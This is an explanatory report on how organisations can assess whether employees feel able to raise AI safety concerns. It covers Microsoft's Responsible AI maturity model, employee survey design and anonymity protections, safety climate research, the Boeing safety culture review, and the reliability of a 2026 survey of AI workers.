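The Microsoft team built the model in two rounds. It first interviewed 47 responsible AI specialists and practitioners, such as data scientists and designers, asking them to describe practices they had seen and say which seemed more or less mature. In the second round, 56 Microsoft experts helped fill gaps and write the levels through 23 focus groups, 17 more interviews and written feedback. Ninety people took part in total, so at least 62% of them worked at Microsoft.

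These interviews are good evidence of what experienced practitioners regard as mature. They can't show that an organisation at level 4 catches more dangerous problems than one at level 2, which would require comparing organisations at different levels. The team's next step in 2023 was to pilot the model inside Microsoft. A later conference paper, *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* (2025), presents 24 dimensions in the same three groups, again drawn from 90 experts. It describes the framework as "an initial step towards a RAI maturity model", a more modest description than the title of the 2023 white paper.

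The dimensions also reflect who chose them. The white paper came from a Microsoft group that does user-experience research, the study of how people use a product. Two of the 24 dimensions cover how well user-experience staff understand AI and how much their colleagues value them. None of the 24 is about raising concerns. A team of safety engineers or employment lawyers might well have chosen different ones.

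### Culture and reporting, level by level

Two dimensions matter most to someone with an AI safety concern. "Leadership and Culture" covers what leaders fund and reward. "RAI compliance processes and infrastructure" covers how the organisation puts its policy into practice. Its running example is the process for employees to report harms.

| Level | Leadership and Culture | How employees report harms |
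|---|---|---|
| 1. Latent | Executives set aside no money or staff for RAI, and the organisation doesn't reward it | No structured process |
| 2. Emerging | The organisation says it values RAI, but a few enthusiasts do the work, without time or rewards | An informal process |
| 3. Developing | Executives fund some of the work. The organisation encourages it but doesn't reward it, and managers cite shipping pressure as a reason to put it off | A structured process, such as a company-wide one for high-risk uses |
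| 4. Realizing | Executives give RAI priority and plan long-term spending on it. The organisation rewards some teams for it | The process also informs the relevant staff, and the organisation deals with harms case by case |
| 5. Leading | Executives set clear targets, and the organisation rewards all AI teams. It releases no product until it has dealt with at least the major known risks | Reporting is part of development, and the organisation responds systematically to each type of harm |

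In the culture column, a company with published principles, an ethics page and enthusiastic speeches is only at level 2 if its executives have committed no money to them. This is a sensible way to judge leaders, because budgets are harder to fake than values. The column is also close to what researchers call safety climate, meaning employees' perceptions of what is valued and rewarded about safety, but its levels describe what the organisation does rather than what employees believe. For example, a company could reward two teams without other employees hearing about it.

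The step from level 3 to level 4 depends largely on rewards, but the requirement is loosely worded. Level 4 requires rewards for "some teams", possibly through performance indicators or recognition from management. A company with 40 AI teams might claim level 4 by praising two of them at an all-staff meeting. The levels also mention only rewards for responsible AI work, not rewards that work against it. If a company paid testers $2,000 for careful safety work and $40,000 for launching on time, it could truthfully say that it rewards safety. An incentive review would find the $40,000 payment, but the maturity model has no place to record it.

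Level 5 includes a rule against releasing a product with major known risks, which is the model's strongest provision for anyone worried about a launch. The rule would not stop the launch in the case of the engineer whose manager cut a ten-day test to four days, because the company doesn't know of any risk that the six missing days might have revealed. Applied literally, the rule gives managers a reason to skip tests that might find a major risk.

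The reporting column has a similar limit because it is about harms, and a missing test hasn't harmed anybody yet. A company could reach level 5 with a process that handles complaints about biased outputs well but has no category for a shortened safety test. Level 5 also requires building reports into development, so the engineer's report might reach someone before the launch rather than a month after it. But a report that goes through the team's own workflow may also reach the manager who stopped the test.

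All five levels describe what the process looks like but not whether anyone uses it, so a company could meet level 5 with a channel that its engineers are afraid to use.

### Disagreement, anonymity and retaliation in the other dimensions

None of the model's 24 dimensions mentions anonymity or retaliation. Several cover related topics, but the two whose names sound most relevant are about other things.

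The "Accountability" dimension covers who takes responsibility when a product harms users or customers. At level 2, the organisation offers superficial documentation and leaves users to watch for problems. At level 5, it has a documented plan for unexpected failures that includes withdrawing a feature and telling customers. The dimension does not require managers to answer to their own staff for how they handle a warning.

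The "Internal transparency" dimension covers documentation. At level 1, information sits in emails and people's memories, and the organisation loses it when someone leaves. At the highest level, the documentation records design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them. This could help the engineer a good deal, because if the manager had to write down why the tests stopped on day four, a reviewer could check the reason later. The dimension doesn't require anyone to record that a colleague objected, and adding that requirement would be an easy improvement.

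"Collaboration within teams" comes closest to measuring whether people speak up. At level 3, teams include people from different disciplines, "but some disciplines are not heard". At level 4, they discuss matters and decide together. This would identify a company that ignores its user researchers as a group, but not one where a software engineer, whose discipline everybody listens to, keeps quiet because of what happened to the last person who disagreed with the boss.

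Two dimensions cover the relationship between product teams and the RAI specialists who advise them. At level 1, teams are adversarial, ignore advice and keep specialists away from the people who know the system. At level 5, the two sides are partners. These descriptions are useful because they show how a concern can be blocked without anyone retaliating. For the specialists, however, level 1 includes being "alarmist", or reacting to a system with many or dire concerns. At level 2 they overwhelm teams with recommendations, and at level 4 they take the team's deadlines into account.

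This is fair advice on working with busy people, since an adviser who lists 60 problems without ranking them will probably get none of them fixed. But the description judges how a specialist raises concerns, not whether the concerns are right, and some AI risks are dire. A warning that an AI system might escape its operators' control is dire, and a product team that wants to launch could use the maturity model's own wording to call it immature. An organisation that uses these two dimensions for AI safety should add a criterion on whether the team checked the concern before deciding it was exaggerated.

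At level 1 of "Identifying RAI risks", only outsiders raise risks, and the examples given are auditors, the media and new employees. This implies that longer-serving employees in the least mature organisations don't raise risks. They may have stopped noticing them or stopped mentioning them. The level description attributes the problem to a lack of awareness, which training could fix, but training would do little for people who know about a risk and are afraid to talk about it.

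Finally, "Motivation for AI products" is mostly about whether a company builds things because people need them or because the technology is new. It also describes what happens when a team finds a problem late. At level 2, the team puts off the fix indefinitely or until a future release, while at level 3 it delays shipping to fix at least the major problems. This is the easiest criterion in the model to check, because it's possible to find out whether a company has delayed launches for such reasons.

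Others working on the same subject have put more emphasis on protection. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and campaigners, published an account of a workshop on what helps responsible AI work inside organisations. According to that account, whistleblower protections are "crucial" to people feeling safe to speak candidly at staff meetings. Teams using Microsoft's model are asked to speak candidly about their leaders, so the model depends on such protections, but it doesn't assess them.

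### How an organisation finds its level

The model has four rules for assigning levels.

- Leaders and teams should both judge every dimension, even though each group knows more about some than others. If their judgements differ, that is a signal that the organisation has room to improve.
- To reach a level, an organisation must meet all of its criteria and have every strength described at the levels below. One missing criterion is enough to keep it down.
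- Nobody should average scores across dimensions. A level 5 in tools is worth less than a level 5 in culture, and progress on one dimension often depends on another.
- Averaging one team-level dimension across several teams is acceptable, but the differences between the teams are more useful than the average.

The levels are also unevenly spaced. Vorvoreanu and colleagues expect the early steps to be the hardest, because an organisation has to create new processes, while later steps may only mean formalising existing ones. They expect most organisations to be at the lower levels and describe level 5 as highly aspirational.

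Microsoft recommends a planning workshop with people from different business units. Vorvoreanu and colleagues give three steps: choose a few dimensions to work on over, say, the next six months, decide what level to aim for on each, and list the actions needed to get there. The steps don't include agreeing on the present level, although checking progress is one of the model's stated uses. An organisation that wants to do this should therefore record where it started and what evidence it had. Participants can also leave out any dimension, so executives who would rather discuss tools than their own priorities can steer the workshop that way.

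The white paper contains no employee questionnaire. Its maturity levels came from interviews and focus groups, and the people who take part in an assessment judge where their organisation stands. The model does include claims that employees could confirm or deny in a survey, such as that some teams are rewarded for responsible AI work. Microsoft's slides for workshop facilitators are worth checking before writing new questions.

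### When leaders say level 4 and teams say level 2

Suppose a company with ten AI teams assesses "Leadership and Culture". Its executives choose level 4 because they have funded a group of 12 RAI specialists for three years and two teams have safety goals in their performance reviews. The teams choose level 2, since most of them have never been rewarded for safety work, and they say it happens only because a few people care about it.

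The company should go through the criteria for level 4 one at a time and look for records of each, because it would learn nothing by settling on level 3 as a compromise.

| Criterion for level 4 | What the records show | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term spending on RAI | A three-year budget for 12 specialists | Yes |
| Rewards for some teams | Safety goals in the reviews of two teams out of ten | Yes |
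| Priority for RAI in executives' decisions | In four of the last ten launches, executives let managers cut safety tests to keep the date | No |

The company best matches level 3, where money is available but people are excused from the work when there is pressure to ship. It fails one criterion for level 4, and level 2 describes an organisation with no budget and no rewards. The average of the two opinions is also 3, but only by coincidence. If the launch records had shown no cuts, the company would have been at level 4 and the average would still have been 3.

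Both groups were partly wrong, and their mistakes call for different remedies. The teams didn't know about the budget, or had never benefited from it, so the company should tell them how to get help from the 12 specialists. The executives knew about each cut but apparently didn't think of it as a decision about priorities. Requiring written approval from someone with no launch target before anyone shortens a safety test would do more for the third criterion than another year of funding.

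The example assumes that the teams said what they thought. In a workshop with executives present, an engineer who privately thinks the company is at level 2 may say level 3, and a team leader who speaks for ten people may say level 4. The gap then shrinks, and the company appears to have improved. A narrow gap may therefore mean either that people agree or that they are afraid to disagree, though a wide gap is still good evidence that something is wrong.

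For the two dimensions on specialists and product teams, the white paper says each side should assess independently and then discuss the results. The company should do the same for culture, where the difference in power is larger. If everyone anonymously writes down a level and one piece of evidence before the meeting, at least the executives can't sway the answers by speaking first. In a company with two or three people per team, the evidence may still reveal who wrote it.

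### Two models that use questionnaires

Other researchers have turned maturity models into surveys. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest. Researchers at Stanford University and the consulting firm Accenture, which paid for the work, surveyed 1,000 organisations in February and March 2024. Every organisation had revenue of at least $500 million, and the respondents were all senior, from board members and chief executives to heads of AI engineering.

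The survey produced two scores out of 100. For organisational maturity, each answer corresponded to one of five levels, worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, and the score was the average. For operational maturity, a company got 100 points for each safeguard it had fully introduced, such as a defence against attacks on the model, and none for any it had only partly introduced.

| Level | Organisational maturity | Operational maturity |
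|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| 2. Assessing | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| 3. Determined | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| 4. Managed | 63.4% | 6.0% |
| 5. Optimized | 8.9% | 0.8% |

72% of companies reached one of the top two levels for their policies and structures, but only 7% did so for their safeguards. Reuel and colleagues conclude that companies are better at planning than at carrying out their plans, and that outsiders may think them better prepared than they are. This is plausible and fits what practitioners told earlier interviewers, but the scoring must account for some of the gap. A company that is still rolling out a framework for managing AI risks is at level 4 on that component, worth 75 points, while one that is still rolling out a safeguard gets no points for it.

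Averaging, which Microsoft's team advises against, can also hide gaps here. Suppose a company is at level 4 on seven of the eight organisational components but offers its staff no training. Its score is 7 × 75 / 8 ≈ 66, well within the range for level 4. Under Microsoft's rules, the missing training would still be recorded as level 1.

The survey covers less of culture than Microsoft's model does. Its "Leadership and Culture" section has two components, support from the top and training. For the first, respondents rated how far the chief executive or the board sponsors responsible AI, so any chief executive who took part had to rate their own support. The survey also found that 72% of companies think employees and users are critical to spotting and reducing risks such as false outputs and data breaches, but it didn't ask whether employees can safely report the risks they spot.

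The second survey is much smaller. In *Piloting a Maturity Model for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Ferreira, Grilo and Maia (2025) tested their own model, rather than Microsoft's, in three companies and two research centres in Portugal. The model has four levels, from Unaware to Strategic, and is based on the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI. None of the guidelines' seven requirements, which include privacy, transparency and human oversight, is about speaking up at work.

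Ferreira and colleagues invited 19 people to respond to 57 statements on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The respondents didn't know how their answers would translate into levels, which made it harder to aim for a particular result. Most took 30 to 40 minutes, though one finished in eight. The researchers then met each organisation for 90 minutes to discuss its report, and the agenda included whether people at different ranks saw things differently.

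Respondents from the same company sometimes disagreed. At a maker of industrial automation with 130 employees, four people took part, including the chief executive. Their answers were broadly similar, but the most senior person was "clearly more optimistic". At a large software company, one of the three respondents thought the company was not aware of any of the requirements and commented that it was only taking its first steps in AI. Another thought it was aware of most of them. The company's official result was in between, at the lowest level for ten items, the second for nine and the third for one. The disagreement was probably more informative than the result, as in the example of the ten teams.

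One optimistic executive doesn't establish that executives in general are too optimistic. The pilot also shows that scores become unreliable when few people answer. At the automation company, two of the four respondents skipped every question on risk management and a third respondent mildly disagreed with all of them, yet the company scored 61% on that item.

### Flattery and the warning against punishment

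Letting an organisation rate its own maturity encourages inflated scores. Executives would like to tell their board that they are at level 4, and vague wording such as "some teams" makes that rating easy to justify. Teams may want a low score because it helps them argue for a larger budget. These motives would widen the gap between leaders' and teams' ratings even if both groups saw the same things.

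Vorvoreanu and colleagues partly address this by asking organisations to use the model as a map and "not as a measurement tool for punitive purposes". They consider looking ahead more important than establishing the current level. People can admit to a level 2 much more easily if nobody loses a bonus or a promotion over it. The argument resembles the case against bonuses for low injury rates.

The warning will be hard to follow, partly because at the model's level 5 executives set performance indicators for responsible AI, and the maturity level is the most convenient indicator available. Once a vice-president's bonus depends on moving from level 3 to level 4, the two teams praised at the all-staff meeting will seem like enough evidence for level 4. An organisation that wants an indicator would do better to use one the vice-president can't dispute, such as the number of planned safety tests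 that teams completed before launch.

Removing the punishment also doesn't stop people from giving honest but overly optimistic answers. Executives answered Reuel and colleagues' survey anonymously, and no bonus depended on their answers, but 72% of their companies still reached the top two levels for policies and structures. Some of these ratings may be accurate, because the companies were large and the survey excluded people with no visibility into responsible AI decisions. The researchers acknowledge that respondents may have given the answers that sounded best. Many executives may also have based their answers on the policy and the budget, which they see, without seeing problems such as the test that stopped on day four.

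The warning therefore suits the use Microsoft's team intended, a private discussion about what to improve next. It also makes a level poor evidence for outsiders, because the people who chose it understood that it would have no consequences. A customer or regulator who hears that an AI company is at level 4 for culture should ask which teams it rewards for safety work and which launches its executives have delayed.

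## Measuring culture with an employee survey

Only a few people take part in a maturity workshop, and their bosses may be in the room. A company can use a survey to question every employee in private, including those who had a concern but never used the reporting channel and so are missing from the channel's statistics. The company has to choose what to measure, write the questions, protect the people who answer, decide whom to ask, interpret the results, act on them and repeat the survey. Mistakes at any of these steps can make the company look safer than it is.

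### Beliefs and experiences

An employee who has never had a concern can still agree with the statement "I could raise a concern here without harm", so the answer only shows what they believe. The statements "I held back a concern in the past year" and "I raised one and got an answer" are about experiences, and the company can compare the totals with its own records.

Suppose 500 people answer a survey and 400 of them say they could raise a concern without harm. In the past year, 80 of the 500 had an AI safety concern, and 32 of those 80 kept it to themselves. The company could truthfully announce that 80% of respondents feel safe, or that only 6% held back a concern. But the useful figure is 40% (32 of 80), because the other 420 people had no concern to raise.

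The survey should also ask those who held back for their main reason, because better protection helps against fear but not against futility.

### Edmondson's seven questions

The standard measure of psychological safety comes from Amy Edmondson, whose hospital study found that better-led units had more detected errors. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, asked people in 51 teams at a manufacturing company to rate seven statements from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 7 ("very accurate"). They cover whether:

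- the team holds mistakes against people (reversed)
- members can bring up problems and tough issues
- people sometimes reject others for being different (reversed)
- it is safe to take a risk
- it is difficult to ask teammates for help (reversed)
- nobody would deliberately undermine the person's efforts
- the team values and uses the person's skills

For the reversed statements, the scorer subtracts the answer from 8, so a higher number always means more safety. Mixing reversed and ordinary statements also makes it easier to spot people who tick the same box for every statement. The average team scored 5.25.

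The scale did well on the usual checks. Its internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when related questions get similar answers) was 0.82. Outside managers who received the teams' work rated higher-scoring teams as asking for feedback and discussing errors more, with a correlation of 0.60. This is more convincing than a correlation between two sets of answers from the same people.

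Teammates also tended to agree with each other and differ from other teams. The intraclass correlation, which measures this, was 0.39 for psychological safety but only 0.03 for how motivated people felt by doing their own job well. Three publications teams with similar resources scored 3.9, 5.0 and 5.9, differences that a single company-wide average would have hidden.

Edmondson studied one company at one time, so the results can't show that psychological safety causes teams to learn. Psychological safety could equally grow when people take small risks and nobody punishes them. For an AI developer, a bigger limitation is that the questions are about teammates. The engineer whose manager stopped a ten-day test on day four could trust every colleague and still fear the vice-president who wants the launch.

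### A safety climate questionnaire from hospitals

For decades, hospitals have measured safety climate, which is what staff think the organisation values and rewards. One of the best-tested instruments is the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire, which was adapted from a survey of airline crews and covers six subjects, including teamwork, working conditions and perceptions of management. Sexton, Helmreich and colleagues described it in 2006 with data from 10,843 health workers in 203 clinical areas in the United States, Britain and New Zealand.

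Its seven safety climate statements cover, among other things, whether staff know the proper channels for safety questions, whether colleagues encourage them to report concerns, and whether it is difficult to discuss errors. People answer on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and each answer converts to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points. A person who averages at least 75 counts as having a positive view, and a unit's result is often the percentage of its staff who do.

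The statement "I would feel safe being treated here as a patient" is especially useful because it lets a nurse give an overall verdict without accusing anyone. An AI developer could ask its staff whether they would be comfortable with a hospital or a power company relying on the model as released. But a company that rewrites a question can't assume that the hospital evidence still applies, or compare its score with a hospital's.

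### Ten questions for an AI developer

A reasonable compromise is to use Edmondson's seven statements unchanged and add a short set of questions about AI safety. The questions below are an untested draft. The survey should begin by defining an AI safety concern and stating that it need not involve a broken rule.

| | Question | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | My team would take it seriously if I questioned a safety test or a launch plan. | Belief about the team |
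| 2 | I could raise an AI safety concern without harm to my pay, projects or career here. | Belief about retaliation |
| 3 | If I raised a concern about a launch, someone able to delay it would consider it in time. | Belief about results |
| 4 | I know where to take a concern if my manager dismisses it. | Knowledge of the channel |
| 5 | A manager here who delays a launch for a good safety reason is as likely to be promoted as one who launches on time. | Safety climate |
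| 6 | In the past 12 months, did you have an AI safety concern about our work? | Experience |
| 7 | If so, did you hold back any such concern? | Experience of silence |
| 8 | If you held back, what was the main reason? | Fear, futility, doubt, not knowing whom to tell, or expecting someone else to speak |
| 9 | If you raised one, did you get an answer that dealt with its substance? | Experience of the response |
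| 10 | If you raised one, did anyone treat you worse afterwards? | Perceived retaliation |

The first five use a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with a separate "don't know". Without that option, people who have never thought about the channel will pick the middle of the scale and look undecided.

Each question should cover one thing. An employee who feels safe but not encouraged can't accurately answer "I feel safe and encouraged to speak up". Questions about experience should cover a limited period, or an incident from 2021 will count against the company in every later survey. Someone who has raised one concern and kept quiet about another can answer "yes" to both questions 7 and 9.

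Before sending out the survey, the designer should ask half a dozen employees in different jobs to think aloud while they answer it. If a security engineer takes "AI safety" to mean biased outputs, the survey's definition needs another sentence.

### Protecting the people who answer

Edmondson's respondents sealed their answers in envelopes that went to her by post, and she coded each questionnaire by team rather than by person. An AI company can get much the same protection by hiring an outside firm to collect the answers and forbidding it by contract to pass on individual responses. Staff should know what information the firm holds about them. If a survey is described as anonymous but sent through a personal link, engineers who realise the link can identify them will stop trusting it.

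The firm also needs a minimum number of answers, often five or ten, below which it doesn't report a group's results. If three people on a team answer and all three say they held back a concern, the manager knows what each of them said. A minimum of ten doesn't fully solve this, because readers can subtract one group's results from another's. If the firm reports that 15 of the 20 people in a department feel safe, and that 14 of the 15 on its largest team do, readers can work out that only one of the other five does. The firm has to check for this problem before it publishes any table, and it should not show managers written comments unless someone has removed the identifying details.

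These rules affect small safety teams most. A five-person team that tests models for dangerous behaviour is too small to have its results reported separately, so the firm combines them with those of a larger group. If one of the five feels safe and 41 of 45 neighbouring engineers do, the combined result is 84%, which hides the 20% score of the team with the most relevant knowledge. Even without a minimum, the team's score would move by 20 percentage points if one person changed their mind.

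It is better to admit that a survey can't measure a group of five. An outside interviewer can instead talk to all five and give directors a summary that the group has approved. If the company has small safety teams in several offices, their survey results can be reported as one group.

For the most sensitive question, "Did you hold back a concern?", each person can toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. Nobody else can then tell whether a particular "yes" is true. If 360 of 600 people say yes, about 300 did so because of the coin, so roughly 60 of the other 300, or 20%, held back a concern. The margin of error is about eight points either way, compared with three for a direct question, and the method is useless for a small team.

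### Whom to ask, and who doesn't answer

Suppose a company invites all 1,000 of its staff, 600 answer, and 80% of those feel safe raising a concern. That is 480 people. If none of the 400 who didn't answer feel safe, the true share is 48%. If all of them do, it is 88%. In general, with response rate a and a share s of respondents who feel safe, the truth lies between

a × s and a × s + (1 − a)

so the gap between the two limits always equals the share who didn't answer. Neither extreme is likely, but there is a good reason to worry more about the lower one, because people who are afraid to speak up may also be afraid to fill in a survey about it. If half of the missing 400 feel safe, the figure is 68%.

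Getting a larger share of people to answer narrows this range, but sending the survey to more people doesn't. A company could invite a random sample of 200 and have the outside firm remind each of them until 190 have answered. If 152 feel safe, the share among all 200 lies between 76% and 81%. Allowing about five points either way for chance in who was invited gives roughly 71% to 86%, much narrower than 48% to 88% and with a third as many answers. But 200 people spread over 80 teams are too few to show which teams have a problem. A company that mainly wants to find those teams has to invite everyone.

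A random sample also has to be large enough. In 2021, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) surveyed 32 of the roughly 1,400 Boeing employees who carried out approvals on its behalf, and a third raised concerns, as MarketBeat reported. Even if the agency chose the 32 at random, the share among all 1,400 could have been anywhere from about a fifth to a half. The result was enough to justify looking further, and the FAA said it would survey the whole group.

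Contractors belong on the list too, since they test many of the models and have the least protection.

### Two teams with the same average

Two teams of eight answer question 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The first team's answers are 4, 4, 5, 4, 4, 3, 4 and 4, and the second team's are 5, 5, 5, 5, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Both average 4, but nearly everyone on the first team is fairly confident, while only half of the second team is certain. The split may follow seniority or visa status.

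An agreement index picks up the difference. For a single question on a five-point scale,

r_wg = 1 − s²/2

where s² is the variance of the team's answers and 2 is the variance we would expect if people chose among the five options at random. The first team has a variance of 0.29 and an index of 0.86. The second has a variance of 1.14 and an index of 0.43. Researchers usually want about 0.7 before they let an average stand for a team, though the cut-off is only a convention.

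Using 2 as the variance of careless answers overstates agreement in most teams, because people who answer without thinking rarely choose "strongly disagree". If their answers fell evenly on 3, 4 and 5, the variance would be 0.67, and the first team's index would drop to 0.57. The second team's would be negative, meaning that its members agree less than people answering without thinking would. The index is therefore better for comparing teams than for certifying that a single team agrees.

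Low agreement is a reason to ask what the four doubtful people have seen. It isn't a fault in itself, and a manager who tries to raise agreement may only teach people to give the same answer. The outside firm should ask the questions, and it should give managers a broad label such as "mixed views" instead of the exact index, because an average of 4 with an index of 1 reveals that all eight people answered 4.

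### Whether survey scores predict accidents

The evidence comes mostly from factories, hospitals and building sites. Christian, Bradley and colleagues combined 90 studies of workplace safety in 2009. The correlation between safety climate and accidents and injuries was about −0.39 when researchers averaged climate over a group, but only −0.14 when they used each individual's own perception. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation that climate accounts for, about 15% and 2%. A group's score is therefore informative about its safety record, but two groups with the same score can have very different records.

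Even the modest link may run partly in the other direction, because people who have just seen a colleague get hurt rate their employer lower. A 2010 meta-analysis by Beus, Payne and colleagues separated studies by timing and found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. It also found that the link was weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, and that questionnaires containing unrelated material inflated it. Employees' perception of management's commitment to safety was the most reliable predictor of injuries.

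Underreporting also distorts the comparison. If a team with a good climate reports 9 of its 10 injuries and a frightened team reports 8 of its 20, researchers who rely on those records will conclude that a good climate leads to more injuries.

Serious AI accidents are too rare at any one company to check survey scores against them. They are also rare in nuclear power, so researchers there use smaller signs of trouble. In 2014, Morrow, Koves and Barnes compared staff surveys at 63 US nuclear plants with measures such as unplanned reactor shutdowns. Better survey scores tended to go with better performance at around the same time, but the evidence on later performance was only tentative. An AI developer could compare its teams' scores with the share of planned safety tests they completed before launch. If teams that skip tests score as high as the others, staff are probably giving polite answers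 rather than accurate ones.

### How the Boeing panel checked what the company said

A survey is more useful alongside other evidence, and the best public example is a review of Boeing. After two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered a panel of experts to examine Boeing's safety culture, including how the company treated the staff who approve work on the FAA's behalf. The panel, which included specialists from NASA and the FAA, worked from March 2023 to February 2024 and reported its findings in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

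The panel split into three teams. One read more than 100 policies and procedures. Another analysed seven surveys, some run by Boeing and some by two unions, and sorted the responses into positive and negative. The third carried out more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each, with people from the assembly line to the board, as well as FAA staff. The teams then compared their findings.

| | In Boeing's documents | From staff |
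|---|---|---|
| Safety culture | A model with five named components | Many did not know about the company's efforts, and the terms confused people |
| Reporting | Speak Up, an online portal opened in 2019, is a preferred route | People distrusted its anonymity and would rather tell their manager |
| Retaliation | A reorganisation separated the FAA's delegates from the business units | Some delegates said that leaders' behaviour or their own assignments changed after they raised concerns |
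| Staying power | A long-term "safety journey" | Staff in every kind of job doubted that it would last |

The panel needed more than one source. The documents alone describe a company with a modern reporting system. A survey could have found that people distrusted Speak Up, but might have left the impression that they stayed silent. In interviews, the panel learned that most people took their concerns to their managers, but it couldn't verify that managers recorded and resolved those concerns systematically. A manager could also end up investigating a report from within their own reporting chain. The panel asked Boeing for figures on whether its protections for the delegates worked, and Boeing provided none.

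The method had weaknesses. Some interviewees said Boeing's legal department had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more careful. Confidentiality agreements kept Boeing's proprietary material out of the report, so outsiders can't check how the panel sorted the survey answers. The panel acknowledged that its method was mainly qualitative. It advised Boeing to run regular culture surveys, use both internal and outside assessors, and have leaders report periodically, for example every quarter, on the resulting corrections until they were complete.

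### What followed at Boeing

The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone. In September 2024, the FAA accepted all of them and said it was tracking each one, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). It is harder to tell whether the culture improved, because the published results come from surveys with different questions.

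In May 2024, four months after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, Boeing surveyed about 2,100 workers. Gulf News reported that fewer than half of frontline manufacturing staff said schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards. Some of the others may have chosen a neutral answer, so this doesn't mean that more than half said it did. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing sets new values after ‘brutal’ employee feedback*, only 27% of employees surveyed in 2025 would highly recommend Boeing as a place to work, and chief executive Kelly Ortberg shared the results at staff meetings. Airways adds that 67% were proud to work there, 42% had confidence in senior leaders, and staff found it difficult to raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

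By early 2026, the share of employees who were proud had risen to 79%, and Boeing's *Culture change continues to gain momentum* (2026) presents this as measurable improvement in the company's culture. But pride can rise because production is going better or because unhappy people have left, and neither would make it safer to report a defect. Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026) reports that employees in the same survey still wanted leaders to be more visible, listen and take action. Anyone judging the reforms would want the 2025 question about retaliation repeated in the same words.

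Boeing has more relevant evidence about the FAA's delegates. In 2025, it surveyed more than 900 employees about interference with their work, and 62% answered. Boeing reports very high awareness of reporting channels and a statistically significant improvement since 2022, which means that chance alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, though it may still be small. Because 38% did not answer, if 80% of respondents gave a particular answer, the true share among everyone surveyed could be anywhere from about 50% to 88%.

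People can also disagree about whether a given score is good. After a 2022 Boeing survey, the retired FAA engineer Mike Dostert told The Spokesman-Review that a quarter of staff still feared retaliation and called this "a terrible result". A company avoids some of this disagreement if it decides before the survey what score would make it act and what it would do.

### Acting on the results and asking again

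Edmondson gave each team its own results after three months, with the company's figures for comparison. An AI company should share results sooner, along with a decision about what to do. If 15 of the 32 employees who stayed silent say they didn't know whom to tell, the company can fix that within a week. If most of them expected nothing to change, the next step is to publish what happened to recent concerns. People who answer honestly and see no response learn that honesty is pointless and may skip the next survey.

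If employees who don't feel safe stopped answering the survey, the company would look better. Suppose 800 of 1,000 staff answer the first year, and 560 of them, or 70%, feel safe. The next year, 200 of those 800 don't answer, including 160 who don't feel safe. The score rises to 87%, or 520 of 600, although nobody has changed their mind. A company should therefore publish the response rate beside every score and treat a falling rate as bad news.

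It is enough to ask most questions once a year, in the same words each time. Asking a few questions after a major launch or a disputed dismissal would show whether the event changed what people believe.

### The claim that 82% of AI workers stay silent

An October 2026 survey seemed to show that silence is normal in the AI industry. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers surveyed had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity or vesting. These reasons match what employees have told researchers and journalists elsewhere, which makes the 82% figure easy to believe, but a reader would still need three things before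 repeating it.

It is unclear who was asked, since "AI workers" could mean engineers who test frontier models or salespeople at a company that resells a chatbot. The question also combines very different concerns. Someone who kept quiet when a colleague exaggerated a product's accuracy is counted the same as someone who kept quiet about a model they thought was dangerous. Staying silent in one meeting is enough to be counted, even for someone who usually speaks up, so the figure doesn't contradict the earlier survey of software practitioners, in which 81% of those who saw ethical issues told senior colleagues at least sometimes.

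How respondents are recruited also affects the result. Suppose only 30% of AI workers have ever stayed silent, but they are 11 times as likely as the others to respond, perhaps because the invitation mentioned safety. They would then make up about 82% of respondents, and increasing the sample from 200 to 10,000 would not correct the error.

Movchan Agency, the British public relations firm that paid for the survey, had a commercial interest in the findings. Its business is getting journalists to write stories, and a finding that most people speak up would have made a poor headline. The survey also reported that many AI workers would leave for a company with a more honest public position, and public relations firms sell help with companies' public positions.

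There is another reason to be cautious about Movchan's survey. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots*, found that the agency had pitched its clients to journalists under the names of publicists who did not exist. Some of these pitches led to published stories, according to PRSA's *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists*, and clients said they had known nothing about it. The agency also did real work. Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026) says its writer had received many legitimate pitches from the agency and interviewed several of the executives it represented. The invented publicists don't prove that the survey's respondents were invented, but they are a good reason to ask for the questionnaire, number of responses and recruitment method, and to treat the 82% figure as an anecdote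 until those are available.

### Better surveys, and the one that is missing

Better-documented surveys mostly ask about other things. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analyses the concerns of nearly 4,000 researchers and publishes the number of responses behind its percentages. Malicious use was among the most frequently mentioned concerns, at 10.6%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Such surveys show that many people in the field are worried, but they can't show whether those people tell their employers.

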